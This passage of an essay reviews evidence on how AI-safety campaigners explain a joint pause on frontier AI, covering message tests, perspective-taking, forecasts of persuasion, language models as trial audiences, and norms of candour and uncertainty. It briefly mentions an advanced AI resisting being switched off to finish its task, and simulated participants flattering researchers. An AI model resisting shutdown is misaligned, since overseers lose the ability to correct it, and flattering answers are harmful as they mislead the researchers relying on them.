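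The audiences differ too. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted a message for the whole public, so they cared about its average effect. ControlAI can write to every lawmaker, meet those who are interested and ignore the rest. A message that bores most people and alarms a few may be very good for collecting a hundred signatures, even though it is bad for building a mass movement. Lawmakers are also used to deciding what to endorse, and the statement they were asked to sign did not call for a pause.

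Both results could also be true of the same audience. A message about extinction might persuade half the lawmakers who hear it, while a message about jobs would persuade two-thirds. ControlAI had no comparison group, so its results can't rule this out.

### The untested question

No published message test from 2026 seems to have compared different answers to the objection "why not just stop?", though a few studies come close. In its June poll of 1,007 likely voters, the AI Policy Institute mostly paired each policy with the strongest objection to it, and mandatory standards still beat every alternative, including a ban. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. These polls show that voters can support rules despite an objection, but the pollsters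 didn't test whether a good reply would increase that support.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* is relevant to the belief that rivals will never stop. Some participants read a scenario in which national security advisers unanimously recommend a military strike to remove a threat. They put the chance of a robust joint pause by the United States and China in the next 100 years at 19%, compared with 13% in the control group. They also gave higher estimates for three other kinds of cooperation, and the combined result for all four was just statistically significant. People may find a deal easier to imagine once they have pictured the alternative. The scenario is an awkward message for campaigners, though, because 38% of those who read it authorised the strike.

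A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show participants the same question, "If it's so dangerous, why don't you just stop?", then randomly assign them different answers, such as a conditional pause, a joint pause or the case for steering. A control group could read a neutral article about AI, as some of the experts did in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Participants would then say whether they support a joint pause, whether they trust the speaker and what they would ask next.

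Such a test would need far more people than most of these studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. For a rise from 50% to 55%, that is about 1,560 per group, compared with 25 readers for each of Wilson's texts. Wilson paid about $1.57 for each of his online participants, so at that rate three answers and a control group would cost roughly $10,000. Half of each group could also read a counterargument before answering, to see which of the three answers survives it best.

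## How well speakers predict their listeners

Until somebody tests how people react to each answer, speakers have to guess. They rely on theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes, wants and will infer from a remark. Anyone explaining in 30 seconds why nobody just stops building AI has to guess what the listener already believes, which word they will misunderstand and which objection they will raise next.

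Suppose a researcher tells a neighbour, "We should pause frontier training until alignment is solved." The neighbour thinks of AI as a chatbot that writes emails, so they can't tell from this why anyone would want to pause it. They might also think "training" means courses for staff. If they then ask whether ChatGPT will still work, the reply the researcher prepared about China won't answer their question.

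### The curse of knowledge

People find it hard to imagine not knowing something they know, a difficulty called the curse of knowledge. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) measures it with a story adapted from earlier work by Birch and Bloom. A girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play. Her sister moves it to a red one and rearranges the room. Participants estimate how likely Vicki is to look first in each of four containers. Vicki can't know that the violin is in the red container, so the probability participants give to red shows how much their own knowledge has distorted their judgment of hers.

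A short "elevator pitch for AI doom" on the forum LessWrong had the same problem. One reader said it could not work for a newcomer because it did not explain what alignment is or why anyone would want it. The reader added that it also did not explain "agentising" (building a language model into a program that pursues tasks by itself) or why it would be dangerous for an AI to train its own successors. The writer conceded that the pitch was unsuitable for many situations but thought it filled a gap left by longer introductions.

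Another reader knew the terms and raised a different objection. Agents might be safer than the model alone if they work by feeding the model's answers back to it, because the model then gets a second chance to refuse a bad plan. That may be wrong, but an expert could reasonably raise it, and a newcomer probably wouldn't think of it. The writer needed to decide which of these readers the pitch was for.

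Jargon is the easiest part of the curse of knowledge to fix, because speakers know that outsiders are familiar with fewer technical terms. Replacing "training successor versions of itself" with "using AI to build the next AI" is almost always an improvement. Predicting an objection is harder, because there are many possible objections and the speaker can't work out which one to expect just from knowing that the listener is different.

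### Imagining and asking

The usual advice is to imagine the other person's perspective. When Eyal and colleagues described their experiments to 336 people, 68% expected participants who did this to judge others more accurately, and 16% expected them to do worse.

In the first 15 experiments, participants tried to read emotions from faces or postures, spot fake smiles or detect lies. Those told to imagine being the person they were judging were slightly less accurate overall than those given no special instructions. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it was inconsistent across experiments. In nine more experiments, people predicted what a partner or a stranger would think of films, jokes, art and other things. Imagining the other person's view did not improve accuracy in these experiments either.

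The last experiment compared imagining a partner's point of view with asking the partner directly. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would respond, on a seven-point scale, to 20 statements, such as one about whether they would like to spend a year in London or Paris. Some predictors used whatever method they liked. Others spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view, and the rest spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

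| What the predictor did | Exactly right, out of 20 | How many they thought they had right | Confidence, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any method | 4.9 | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 | 7.1 |
| Asked about all 20 statements | 8.6 | 14.8 | 7.6 |

Random guessing would get about three right. The gap between 4.9 and 4.0 could be due to chance, but asking clearly helped. People who asked got more than twice as many answers right as people who imagined, but were hardly more confident. A speaker's confidence about what conservatives or engineers will say is therefore little evidence that the speaker is right.

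In one way, the comparison overstates how much asking helps, because the people who asked had just heard their partner's opinions on the same statements used in the test. Other predictors could ask about only half the statements, and they improved only on that half. But Eyal and colleagues chose statements that had little to do with one another. Opinions about AI are probably more connected, so a voter's answer about China may also help a speaker predict their view of inspectors.

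A campaigner also has to predict strangers, whereas these couples had been together for ten years on average. If people get only a quarter of their own partner's answers right, one conversation with a legislator's aide is a poor basis for predicting what the next aide will say.

### Professional forecasts

*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people who write political messages for a living can predict which ones persuade. It used 172 messages on 21 issues, including cannabis, student debt and border security, taken from sources such as advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. About 23,000 people gave their opinions after reading messages on three issues or, in the control group, no messages.

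Broockman and colleagues then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict how well the messages had worked. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public expected messages to be more powerful than they are, and once the researchers allowed for that, the practitioners were not meaningfully better than the public. Neither long experience nor expertise in the issue helped. Yet 91% of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

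Prediction is difficult partly because messages on one issue often work about equally well. Fewer than 400 people on average read each message, so some of the measured differences were due to chance, which nobody could have predicted. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, looked at 617 advertisements that US campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. They found small differences in how well the advertisements worked, and common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive predicted those differences only in some contexts.

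In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople forecast how seven messages about masks would affect Republicans and Democrats. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, and the forecasts were somewhat related to the results. But every group overestimated the effects, and the forecasts were less accurate for Democrats, partly because the messages had not affected them.

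Campaigners can still learn from experience. The practitioners had to predict average changes in opinion, which a campaigner rarely gets to see. García Martínez's list of lawmakers' objections, by contrast, records what people asked. Her view that one opening works better than another is closer to the kind of judgement that Broockman and colleagues found unreliable.

### Language models as a trial audience

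A cheaper alternative is to try a message on a language model first. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of imaginary Americans, along with the messages and questions from 70 real survey experiments, and had it predict how each person would answer. They compared the predicted answers of people who had seen a message with those of people who hadn't, then checked the difference against the real result.

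The archive contained 469 effects measured on 119,330 people. GPT-4's predictions were strongly correlated with the real effects and about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many humans. This was also true for studies that came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just repeating published results. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean that predicted and real effects rose and fell in perfect proportion.

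Pooled human forecasts did well here, although practitioners and the public did badly when Broockman and colleagues tested them. One possible reason is that averaging many guesses cancels out some individual errors. The 70 experiments also covered different subjects, and it is easier to tell a strong experiment from a weak one than to choose between two similar arguments for the same policy. GPT-4's correlations were lower for 15 "megastudies", which test many interventions against one another. A campaigner choosing among five answers to "why not just stop?" has a task more like predicting the results of a megastudy.

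Bickley, an economics researcher in Australia, points out that GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Researchers who use such predictions to plan a real test may recruit too few people. If the model predicts a rise in support from 50% to 55%, 1,560 people per group are usually enough to detect it, but if the true rise is half that, researchers need about 6,260 per group.

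Other tests support using models to screen ideas. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy on 276 experiments in real-world settings, but lower accuracy when the experiments involved ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. Warnings about AI often raise ethical dilemmas, so accuracy could be lower for them too. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, repeated three foreign-policy experiments with simulated participants, including some group decisions. The simulated effects went in the right direction but could be too large or too small.

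Models are less reliable at predicting a particular person. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports that "digital twins", simulations of specific individuals, do not yet reproduce those individuals' views. Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* warns that simulated people can also give less varied answers than real ones and may try to please the researcher. This is a serious drawback for a speaker looking for objections, who most needs to hear unusual or hostile questions.

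GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may predict better. But a model whose training data ended before July 2026 has no data on how people reacted to the Hugging Face break-in. Campaigners can reasonably ask a model for twenty possible objections, as long as they then check which ones people actually raise.

### Separate pitches for separate audiences

A campaigner who knows that audiences differ may want to write a different pitch for each. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments in May 2024 that bear on whether this is worth the effort. The first, on immigration, had 1,862 American participants. The second, on whether teachers should bring their own political and social views into the classroom, had 1,819.

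GPT-4 argued against each participant's opinion in one of four ways. It wrote one generic message, wrote one message tailored to the participant's personal details and politics, debated them over six turns, or held a six-turn "motivational interview", asking questions that might lead them to persuade themselves. Two control groups received no persuasion on the issue.

Most treatments moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The tailored message and the debate did not clearly beat the generic message. The motivational interview, which Argyle and colleagues had expected to work best, was often the weakest and had no clear effect on views about immigration. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about two points between treatments, so any advantage from tailoring was probably smaller than that.

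This is a reason for someone arguing about AI to spend the time on one good argument. Telling conservatives that a joint pause protects American families, and liberals that it restrains powerful corporations, may be hardly more persuasive than telling everybody how the pause would work. Anyone who hears both versions may also wonder which one the speaker believes.

Argyle and colleagues tested only tailoring that mostly changed how a message was presented. They checked that GPT-4 made much the same arguments in every condition. A speaker who learns that an audience has misunderstood "stop" and corrects the mistake changes the information people receive, and the experiments don't show that this is useless. The participants also had no particular decision to make, unlike an aide who must advise a legislator on a bill.

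The debate result is weak evidence against the idea that ControlAI's briefings work because someone is there to answer questions. But six short exchanges with a chatbot are very different from 45 minutes with a person, and nobody argued for the other side after the generic message. Being able to reply may matter mainly when an opponent has just spoken.

### The competition for one-liners

In 2022 the AI Safety Arguments Competition offered prizes for one-liners and short paragraphs that would make policymakers, technology executives and AI researchers take the risks of AI seriously. Many entries assumed knowledge their intended readers lacked. One compared a future AI with AlphaZero, DALL-E 2, GPT-3 and an "NFT smart contract" in a few lines, terms that would mean little to most legislators.

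A critic on LessWrong objected that the contest rewarded arguments for being convincing, whether or not they were true, and paid for only one side of the case. The organisers replied that they would reject misleading arguments and wanted ones that were both sound and persuasive. The critic still had a point, because judges who measure only how much an audience's concern rises have no reason to mark down a weak argument that persuades. One entrant, for example, wrote an appeal to politicians' sense of duty, then admitted in a note that it was not a strong argument but might be a good way to argue.

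Another commenter proposed scoring entries by how well people understood the argument afterwards, using a version of the ideological Turing test. The economist Bryan Caplan suggested the original test in 2011, based on Alan Turing's test of whether a machine could pass for a human. A person tries to answer questions as an opponent would, and judges who hold the opposing view try to pick out the impostor.

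In the version proposed for the competition, people would hear an explanation and then take a multiple-choice test on what someone worried about AI would say. For example:

*Why might an advanced AI system resist being switched off?*

- It would be angry with the people who built it.
- It would be afraid of dying.
- It could not finish its task if it were off.

Worried researchers usually give the third answer. If most people choose the first or second, they have taken the explanation as a story about an evil or conscious machine, and the speaker knows what to fix. A slogan that frightens people without explaining anything would score badly. The commenter also hoped that such explanations would persuade people only if their reasoning was correct. That is optimistic, since people can understand a bad argument and still be persuaded by it.

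The commenter also noted that listeners may lose interest before they understand anything. A one-liner might do better just by making people want to hear more. A test of understanding suits a 45-minute briefing, or perhaps a 30-second answer, better than a slogan on a placard.

The same test can show whether speakers understand their opponents. A supporter of a pause could write the best 30-second case for continuing, mix it with three written by people who do want to continue, and ask others on that side to identify the fake. Zvi Mowshowitz attempted this without judges when he restated Scott Alexander's views. Leaving out the judges would be unwise, because in experiments by Eyal and colleagues, people who had only imagined another person's view could not tell how badly they were doing.

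### Hearing a unilateral pause

In Alexander's dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, the supporter repeatedly proposes a "bilateral" pause, but the opponent keeps taking it to mean a unilateral one. The supporter guesses that the real objection might be a fear of losing AI's benefits or the chatbots people already use. The supporter has an answer prepared for each guess, but all the guesses are wrong.

The supporter tries to predict the opponent's objections but keeps coming up with ones that a thoughtful supporter would raise. The supporter might have done better to ask, "What do you think would happen in China on the day we paused?" The reply would show whether the opponent had missed the word "bilateral" or had heard it but didn't believe the pause would be bilateral.

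The supporter's wording also makes the mistake more likely. The first sentence begins with what America needs to do and ends with "pause AI". "Bilateral" and "unilateral" sound alike, and most people don't use either word. "China stops on the same day we do, and each side inspects the other" would be harder to mishear.

To show that hardly anyone wants a unilateral pause, the supporter quotes David Krueger, who spoke at a protest for a pause. In Krueger's three steps, company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, then the world. He seems to mean that each party would promise to stop once the others had promised too. But in Geoffrey Irving's kind of conditional pause, one company stops first and restarts if nobody follows. Most leading AI companies are American, so a listener with Irving's meaning in mind could reasonably think Krueger's first step is for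 America to stop before China has agreed to anything.

Alexander wrote both parts, and the opponent is a caricature who would fail an ideological Turing test. A better opponent might say, "I heard you. I think a joint pause would become unilateral, because American companies would face courts and journalists, while Chinese companies could cheat in secret." To answer this argument about enforcement, the supporter would have to explain how the inspections would work. Most of the conservative men who worried about China in the dial tests were more open to a joint pause than Alexander's opponent.

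### Writing down the next question

Speakers can apply this with fairly little effort. They write down the question they expect each audience to ask next, give the answer to people from that audience, compare the real questions with the predictions, and revise. Writing the predictions down first matters because a question often seems obvious once somebody has asked it.

The table gives a first set of predictions about how three listeners would respond to the sentence "The United States and China should both stop training more powerful AI, with inspectors checking each other's data centres." It also gives a possible follow-up for each listener.

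| Listener | Predicted next question | Possible misreading | Possible follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative voter | "How would we know China had really stopped?" | "Inspectors" means a world body that could give orders to American companies. | "Neither side stops until inspections are ready. Ours would be in their data centres, and theirs would be in ours." |
| Legislator's aide | "What do you want my boss to do?" | This is a treaty, so it is the president's job. | "Congress could start by paying for the inspection technology, which any agreement would need." |
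| Machine-learning researcher | "More powerful by what measure?" | "Training" includes small experiments and adjustments to existing models. | "The limit would cover training runs above a set amount of computing power, and it would have to fall as algorithms improve." |

The first prediction has some support from the dial tests, and the second from lawmakers' doubts about who would enforce the rules. The third is a guess, and all three could be wrong, which is the reason for asking.

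The speaker might then find ten people of each kind and read them the sentence once. The best first question is "What would change if this happened?", because the reply shows whether they misunderstood the sentence. The second is "What would you ask me next?" Showing people the predicted questions would spoil the exercise, since they could just pick one.

Ten is enough to discover most common objections. If a share *p* of an audience would raise an objection, the chance of hearing it at least once from *n* people chosen at random is

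1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one person in five would raise an objection, a speaker who asks ten people has an 89% chance of hearing it, and a speaker who asks five has a 67% chance. Ten people are still far too few to measure how common the objection is. If three of the ten raise it, the true share could easily be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Friends of the campaign are a poor sample, however many the speaker asks.

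Suppose six of the ten voters ask whether they would lose ChatGPT, and only one mentions China. The prediction was wrong, and the speaker should add "You'd keep the AI you have now" before saying more about inspectors. If several researchers and aides also misunderstood what would stop, the speaker should include this in the main sentence for everyone. If only the researchers ask how to measure a model's power, the speaker can wait for a researcher to ask before explaining it. The speaker gives all three audiences the same proposal and changes only the follow-up.

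Speakers can revise too far. Conservative voters might like the sentence better if it mentioned American inspectors in China and left out Chinese inspectors in America. But they would then be approving a different agreement, and anyone who knew the details would ask why the speaker had hidden half of it.

The revised version needs ten new listeners, because the first ten have already heard the explanation. Someone who wants AI development to continue can use the same method. They might expect "A pause would delay cures" to make people ask which cures, but find that they instead ask why companies can't make medical AI without building superintelligence.

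## Candour, uncertainty and the speaker's own conduct

The better speakers are at predicting their listeners, the more easily they can mislead them. A 30-second answer leaves out nearly everything, so honesty can't mean telling the whole truth. It can reasonably mean meeting four conditions:

- The speaker doesn't rely on a premise they reject. Someone who lobbies for a treaty in private shouldn't say on air that coordination is impossible.
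- The speaker doesn't claim more certainty than they have. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% shouldn't say "this will kill us".
- The speaker doesn't hide an interest that listeners would want to know about, such as shares in an AI company.
- The speaker doesn't use one concern to win support for something they want because of another concern, which they never mention.

Omissions are the hardest to judge. One test is whether listeners would want to take back their agreement if they learned what the speaker had left out. Voters who support inspecting data centres won't care that the speaker skipped the details of chip-making, but they may care a great deal if the speaker thinks inspections are nearly useless and supports them only as a step towards a permanent ban.

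### The dispute over bluntness

Leahy and Alfour (2023), two founders of the AI company Conjecture, set a stricter standard in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They wrote that people who hide their beliefs in ways that predictably mislead others are lying, whatever their intentions. They were criticising AI safety researchers who privately thought a saner world would already have stopped but publicly promoted responsible scaling policies, which are a company's own rules about the safeguards it needs before it builds or releases more capable models. As a result, Leahy and Alfour say, outsiders kept telling them that hardly anyone in AI safety wanted to stop.

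This is their best argument, because a cautious speaker can easily overlook the harm in keeping quiet. Each person who does so makes the next person who speaks up sound more extreme.

Their evidence that many colleagues were hiding such a wish comes from private conversations, and some of those colleagues may have believed something more complicated. In the comments on *Lying is cowardice not strategy*, one critic roughly estimated the chance of doom at 35% overall, 25% if the US government paused the training of larger models in 2024, 5% with a good regulator and 3% with a full international pause of at least ten years. Someone who believes this can promote regulation without hiding anything, because they expect it to do far more good than the US pause. But they also think the full international pause would be best, and should say so if asked what would be ideal.

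Another commenter thinks it is normal in politics to leave out beliefs that sound extreme, but considers it lying to play down the risk when asked directly. A third applied this distinction to a Senate hearing. Senator Gary Peters had asked Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, how much risk artificial general intelligence posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny said he didn't know, then listed measures that would help either way, such as outside testing. The commenter suspected that Matheny was more worried than he sounded.

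A guess about Matheny's private views is poor evidence that he misled anyone. "I don't know" is an honest answer unless the speaker has an estimate in mind, which would make it misleading.

"Lying" is too strong a word for people who stay silent but answer truthfully when asked. Still, a television audience never gets to ask, so speakers on air have more reason to volunteer what they think.

Nate Soares makes a more practical case for bluntness in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks listeners adopt the speaker's attitude to a claim, so if people seem ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, they teach others to dismiss the idea. He uses "courage" to mean saying what one believes, and he accepts that an arrogant tone can backfire.

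Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024. A friend who had helped draft it concluded that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had never understood the bill as a response to a threat of extinction, partly because annual reports are such a minor remedy for one. He admits that each of them took the veto as support for what they already thought.

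He also cites the response to the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before publication, they asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not endorse it in public. So a blunt message doesn't repel every serious person, but the response is weak evidence that it gets politicians to act.

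One critic, commenting on *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, asked who would have switched from opposing SB 1047 to supporting it if the bill had been stronger. The critic also thought Washington had become more receptive because AI had improved, not because anyone had spoken more bravely. Soares replied that, as far as he remembered, he had expected a franker bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public debate.

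Another commenter explained why someone who puts the risk at 25% might not be able to say honestly that the race "is ridiculous and should stop". A badly designed halt could leave the world worse off, so that person would first have to say which kind of halt they want.

People who prefer moderation worry most about credibility. A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay says congressional staff may dismiss an idea after a clumsy meeting with newcomers, which puts a more experienced group with a similar proposal at a disadvantage six months later. The commenter had also heard second-hand of someone in Washington who lost standing by admitting to a fear of AI takeover. But the commenter suspects that this caution makes everyone say the same things, which keeps the idea sounding extreme.

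Moderates also want to keep their access to officials and companies. Leahy and Alfour call this "lying for personal gain", which is unfair to people who want influence in order to prevent a catastrophe. But the wish to keep access can justify silence indefinitely, because there will always be a future meeting that candour might put at risk. Building a coalition is a more respectable reason for moderation. People with different fears can sign a mild statement together, as the employees of AI companies did in July 2026, without misleading anyone, provided they explain their own views when asked.

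Alarming language can also do harm. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and the man police arrested had written online about existential risk, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The Center for AI Safety parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the words. This is a good reason to avoid violent language, but speakers can still say frankly that AI could kill everyone.

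A trial could test both sides' predictions. Researchers could randomly assign briefings to open with either extinction or a milder concern, then count how many legislators accept a second meeting, support a modest bill or speak out within a year. The moderates would be wrong about credibility if the frank briefings did no worse on any of these measures, and Soares would be wrong if the frank briefings led legislators to turn away later visitors with milder proposals.

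ControlAI's record is already evidence against the most cautious moderates' view, since many British lawmakers signed its statement after briefings that Andrea describes as "without mincing words". But a trial of separate briefings couldn't test Leahy and Alfour's claim that candour becomes easier when many people practise it at once.

### A 10% chance of extinction

Speakers often fear that admitting uncertainty will make listeners trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of this in which 1,122 people read a short text containing a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, some saw it with a range, and the rest read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows average trust out of 7.

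| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure with a vague warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small drop from 4.52 to 4.31 could be due to chance, but when van der Bles and colleagues pooled four experiments, they found that a range slightly reduced trust in the number, though not in the source. The vague warning reduced trust in both more than the range did. Adding only the word "estimated" had little effect, because readers didn't notice the uncertainty. In another experiment, on the BBC News website, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" trusted it about as much as those who saw no range.

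*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same for COVID-19 statistics among 10,519 people in 12 countries. Its second study, of 2,309 British adults, is more relevant to AI because half of the participants read a forecast. The forecast was about 591 deaths a day in the coming week, and adding a range of 371 to 1,081 did not significantly reduce trust in the number or its source. But admitting uncertainty did not increase trust in either study.

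Averages can hide opposite reactions to a speaker who admits uncertainty. According to *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, admitting uncertainty may make a speaker seem more honest and, to some people, less competent. In earlier studies reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

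Candour can also make people less willing to act. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports that people who read how uncertain the evidence was became less likely to say they would wear glasses to protect themselves against COVID-19. That is a sensible response to weak evidence, and a campaigner who is honest about AI should expect some people to respond the same way.

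The claim "AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone" differs from all of these statistics because the 10% is somebody's judgement, whereas statisticians can calculate a range for unemployment from the size of their survey. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' estimates from 0%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100%, by Yudkowsky. Listeners can learn from that range only that the experts disagree. The paper also reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 5% on average, of which AI accounts for about three percentage points.

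Survey results vary too. Scott Alexander cites a survey that supports a figure of at least 10%. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares use for comparison, 1,321 researchers answered a similar question, and their median answer was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures. A speaker could find a respectable source for 5%, 10% or 16%, which is a good reason to say where the number comes from.

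An honest answer should therefore make clear whose estimate it gives, what the estimate covers, and whether it assumes that nobody intervenes. For example: "My own guess is a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone within a decade if we carry on like this. Other researchers' guesses run from almost nothing to almost certain." That takes 30 of the 75 words available, but it is better than "nobody really knows", the kind of vague warning that reduced trust the most in the experiments.

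A speaker can admit that experts disagree and still recommend precautions. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a Canadian study where people read about an invented micro-organism in tap water whose dangers were in dispute. They trusted the government marginally more when it called the organism a potential risk and advised precautions. The effect was small and the subject was very different from AI, so the study only suggests that a short answer can combine an admission of disagreement with a call for precautions.

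Speakers also have to decide whether to mention the other side's case. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) cites earlier research in which people generally found one-sided messages less trustworthy than balanced ones. In the paper's own experiment, 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income that described either only its benefits or both its benefits and its costs. The study was mainly about labels on AI-written text, but it also reports that the one-sided article lowered readers' interest in the policy.

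Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review of older experiments found that messages that raised an objection and answered it persuaded people more than one-sided messages did. Outside advertising, messages that raised an objection without answering it persuaded people less than one-sided messages did. The second result fits AI Impacts' finding that estimates of the risk tended to fall when counterarguments appeared without replies. Someone who wants a pause can therefore say "it would delay some medical advances" without weakening their case, if they have time to explain why the delay is worth it.

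### Warning of a danger while building it

Many people who give these answers help to build the AI they warn about. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) studied why people dislike those who condemn what they do themselves. They argue that condemning something implies that one doesn't do it, so hypocrites give a false impression of their own conduct.

In one set of experiments, condemning bad behaviour convinced people of the speaker's good conduct better than directly claiming to behave well. Participants also judged hypocrites more harshly than people who simply lied about behaving well. They did not think badly of speakers who condemned something and admitted doing it too, but admitting to an unrelated fault didn't help.

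Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016) tested a case closer to AI in *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice*. People who read that a climate researcher used a lot of energy found the researcher less credible and were less inclined to save energy themselves.

An AI company's conduct should matter more than a climate scientist's. One scientist's home heating barely affects the climate, but a frontier company is creating the danger it describes, so its decisions are much better evidence of what its leaders believe. Transformer quotes Daniel Filan of METR, who made a similar comparison. He said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something was going wrong.

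In another way, the research on hypocrisy fits AI companies less well. A company that says "we should all slow down" isn't necessarily condemning its rivals. Its leaders can sincerely want a rule that binds everybody, just as a driver can want a lower speed limit while keeping up with the traffic. But they give a false impression if they add that nobody takes safety more seriously, because many listeners will assume the company would stop if the danger became serious.

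The experiments also suggest admitting the contradiction itself, as in "We're building it too". Confessing to something else, as in "We've made mistakes", probably won't help. In the comments on his essay, Soares suggests that an employee could say that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, but that they are trying to build it because they expect to do it better than the next person. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) similarly urges employees who would prefer a ban to say so publicly.

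People may be less forgiving when the stakes are this high. Someone who hears "this could kill your children, and I'm building it" has more to fear than a participant judging a stranger in an experiment, and Evan Hubinger's frank reply in September 2026 drew a hostile reaction. Admissions can also become routine and commit the company to nothing. They are more convincing if the company names something outsiders can check, such as a test result that would make it stop. Speakers who have changed their minds, as Dario Amodei did about a slowdown, should also say so, because listeners who find the old statement may doubt the new one.

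### Starting with jobs and ending with extinction

The Engagious script mentions catastrophe only after jobs, children and other familiar concerns. A technology founder argues for that order in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, citing a trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026. The lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14.

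More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the study is better evidence of how people act than one that asks them to rank slogans. But signing because data centres use too much water does not imply support for halting frontier development.

The founder hopes that people who come to the subject through children's safety will then learn about the larger risks. The essay cites as a precedent the case of Molly Russell, a British girl whose death drew attention to harmful content on social media. The law that followed, the Online Safety Act, covered far more than the harm in her case. This supports starting with a specific harm but not hiding a larger aim, since Parliament debated the wider law in public.

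Every speaker has to put topics in some order, and most teachers start with what listeners already know. Starting with jobs or children is harmless if the speaker cares about them, mentions extinction before asking for anything, such as a signature, and proposes measures that would help with the problems they began with. Otherwise it is misleading. For example, a ban on training larger models would do little for a parent whose child already confides in a chatbot, so it would be misleading to present the ban as a solution to that parent's problem.

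John Sherman's approach passes this test if he is as open with parents as he is with journalists. He told Transformer that extinction is his main concern and that campaigners need to take "side roads" to reach that subject. The writer Anton Leicht fears that a movement built on everyone's worries would neglect extinction altogether. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he also expects it to confuse the policy debate with misguided proposals. If he is right, campaigners who hide their main concern to win a policy may still fail to get it.

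Raising jobs before extinction is riskier in a 30-second answer than in a focus group, because an interviewer may interrupt. A speaker who spends 50 words on jobs may never get to extinction risk, leaving the audience with only the argument the speaker thinks is secondary. The speaker can prevent this by saying near the start, "I'm worried about jobs, and even more worried that we'll lose control of it."

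### One answer, rewritten

Suppose an interviewer asks an employee of a frontier AI company, "If it could kill everyone, why don't you just stop?" The employee puts the chance of extinction within a decade at about 10% and owns shares in the company. They think a joint pause is possible and would welcome one, but expect that less careful rivals would take the lead if their company paused alone.

| | Answer |
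|---|---|
| Evasive | That's a great question, and nobody takes safety more seriously than we do. Like any powerful technology, AI brings some risks as well as enormous benefits. We could cure diseases that have plagued us for centuries. But if we stopped tomorrow, China would just carry on, and stopping everyone simply isn't possible. So the responsible thing is to stay at the frontier, work closely with governments, and make sure this technology benefits all of humanity. |
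| Honest | I think there's about a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, though other researchers disagree. I help build it and own shares in the company. I'd like every company to stop until we know how to control it. If we stopped alone, I think our rivals would carry on with less care. I could be wrong about that. If they agreed to stop, with inspectors, I'd want us to stop that day. |

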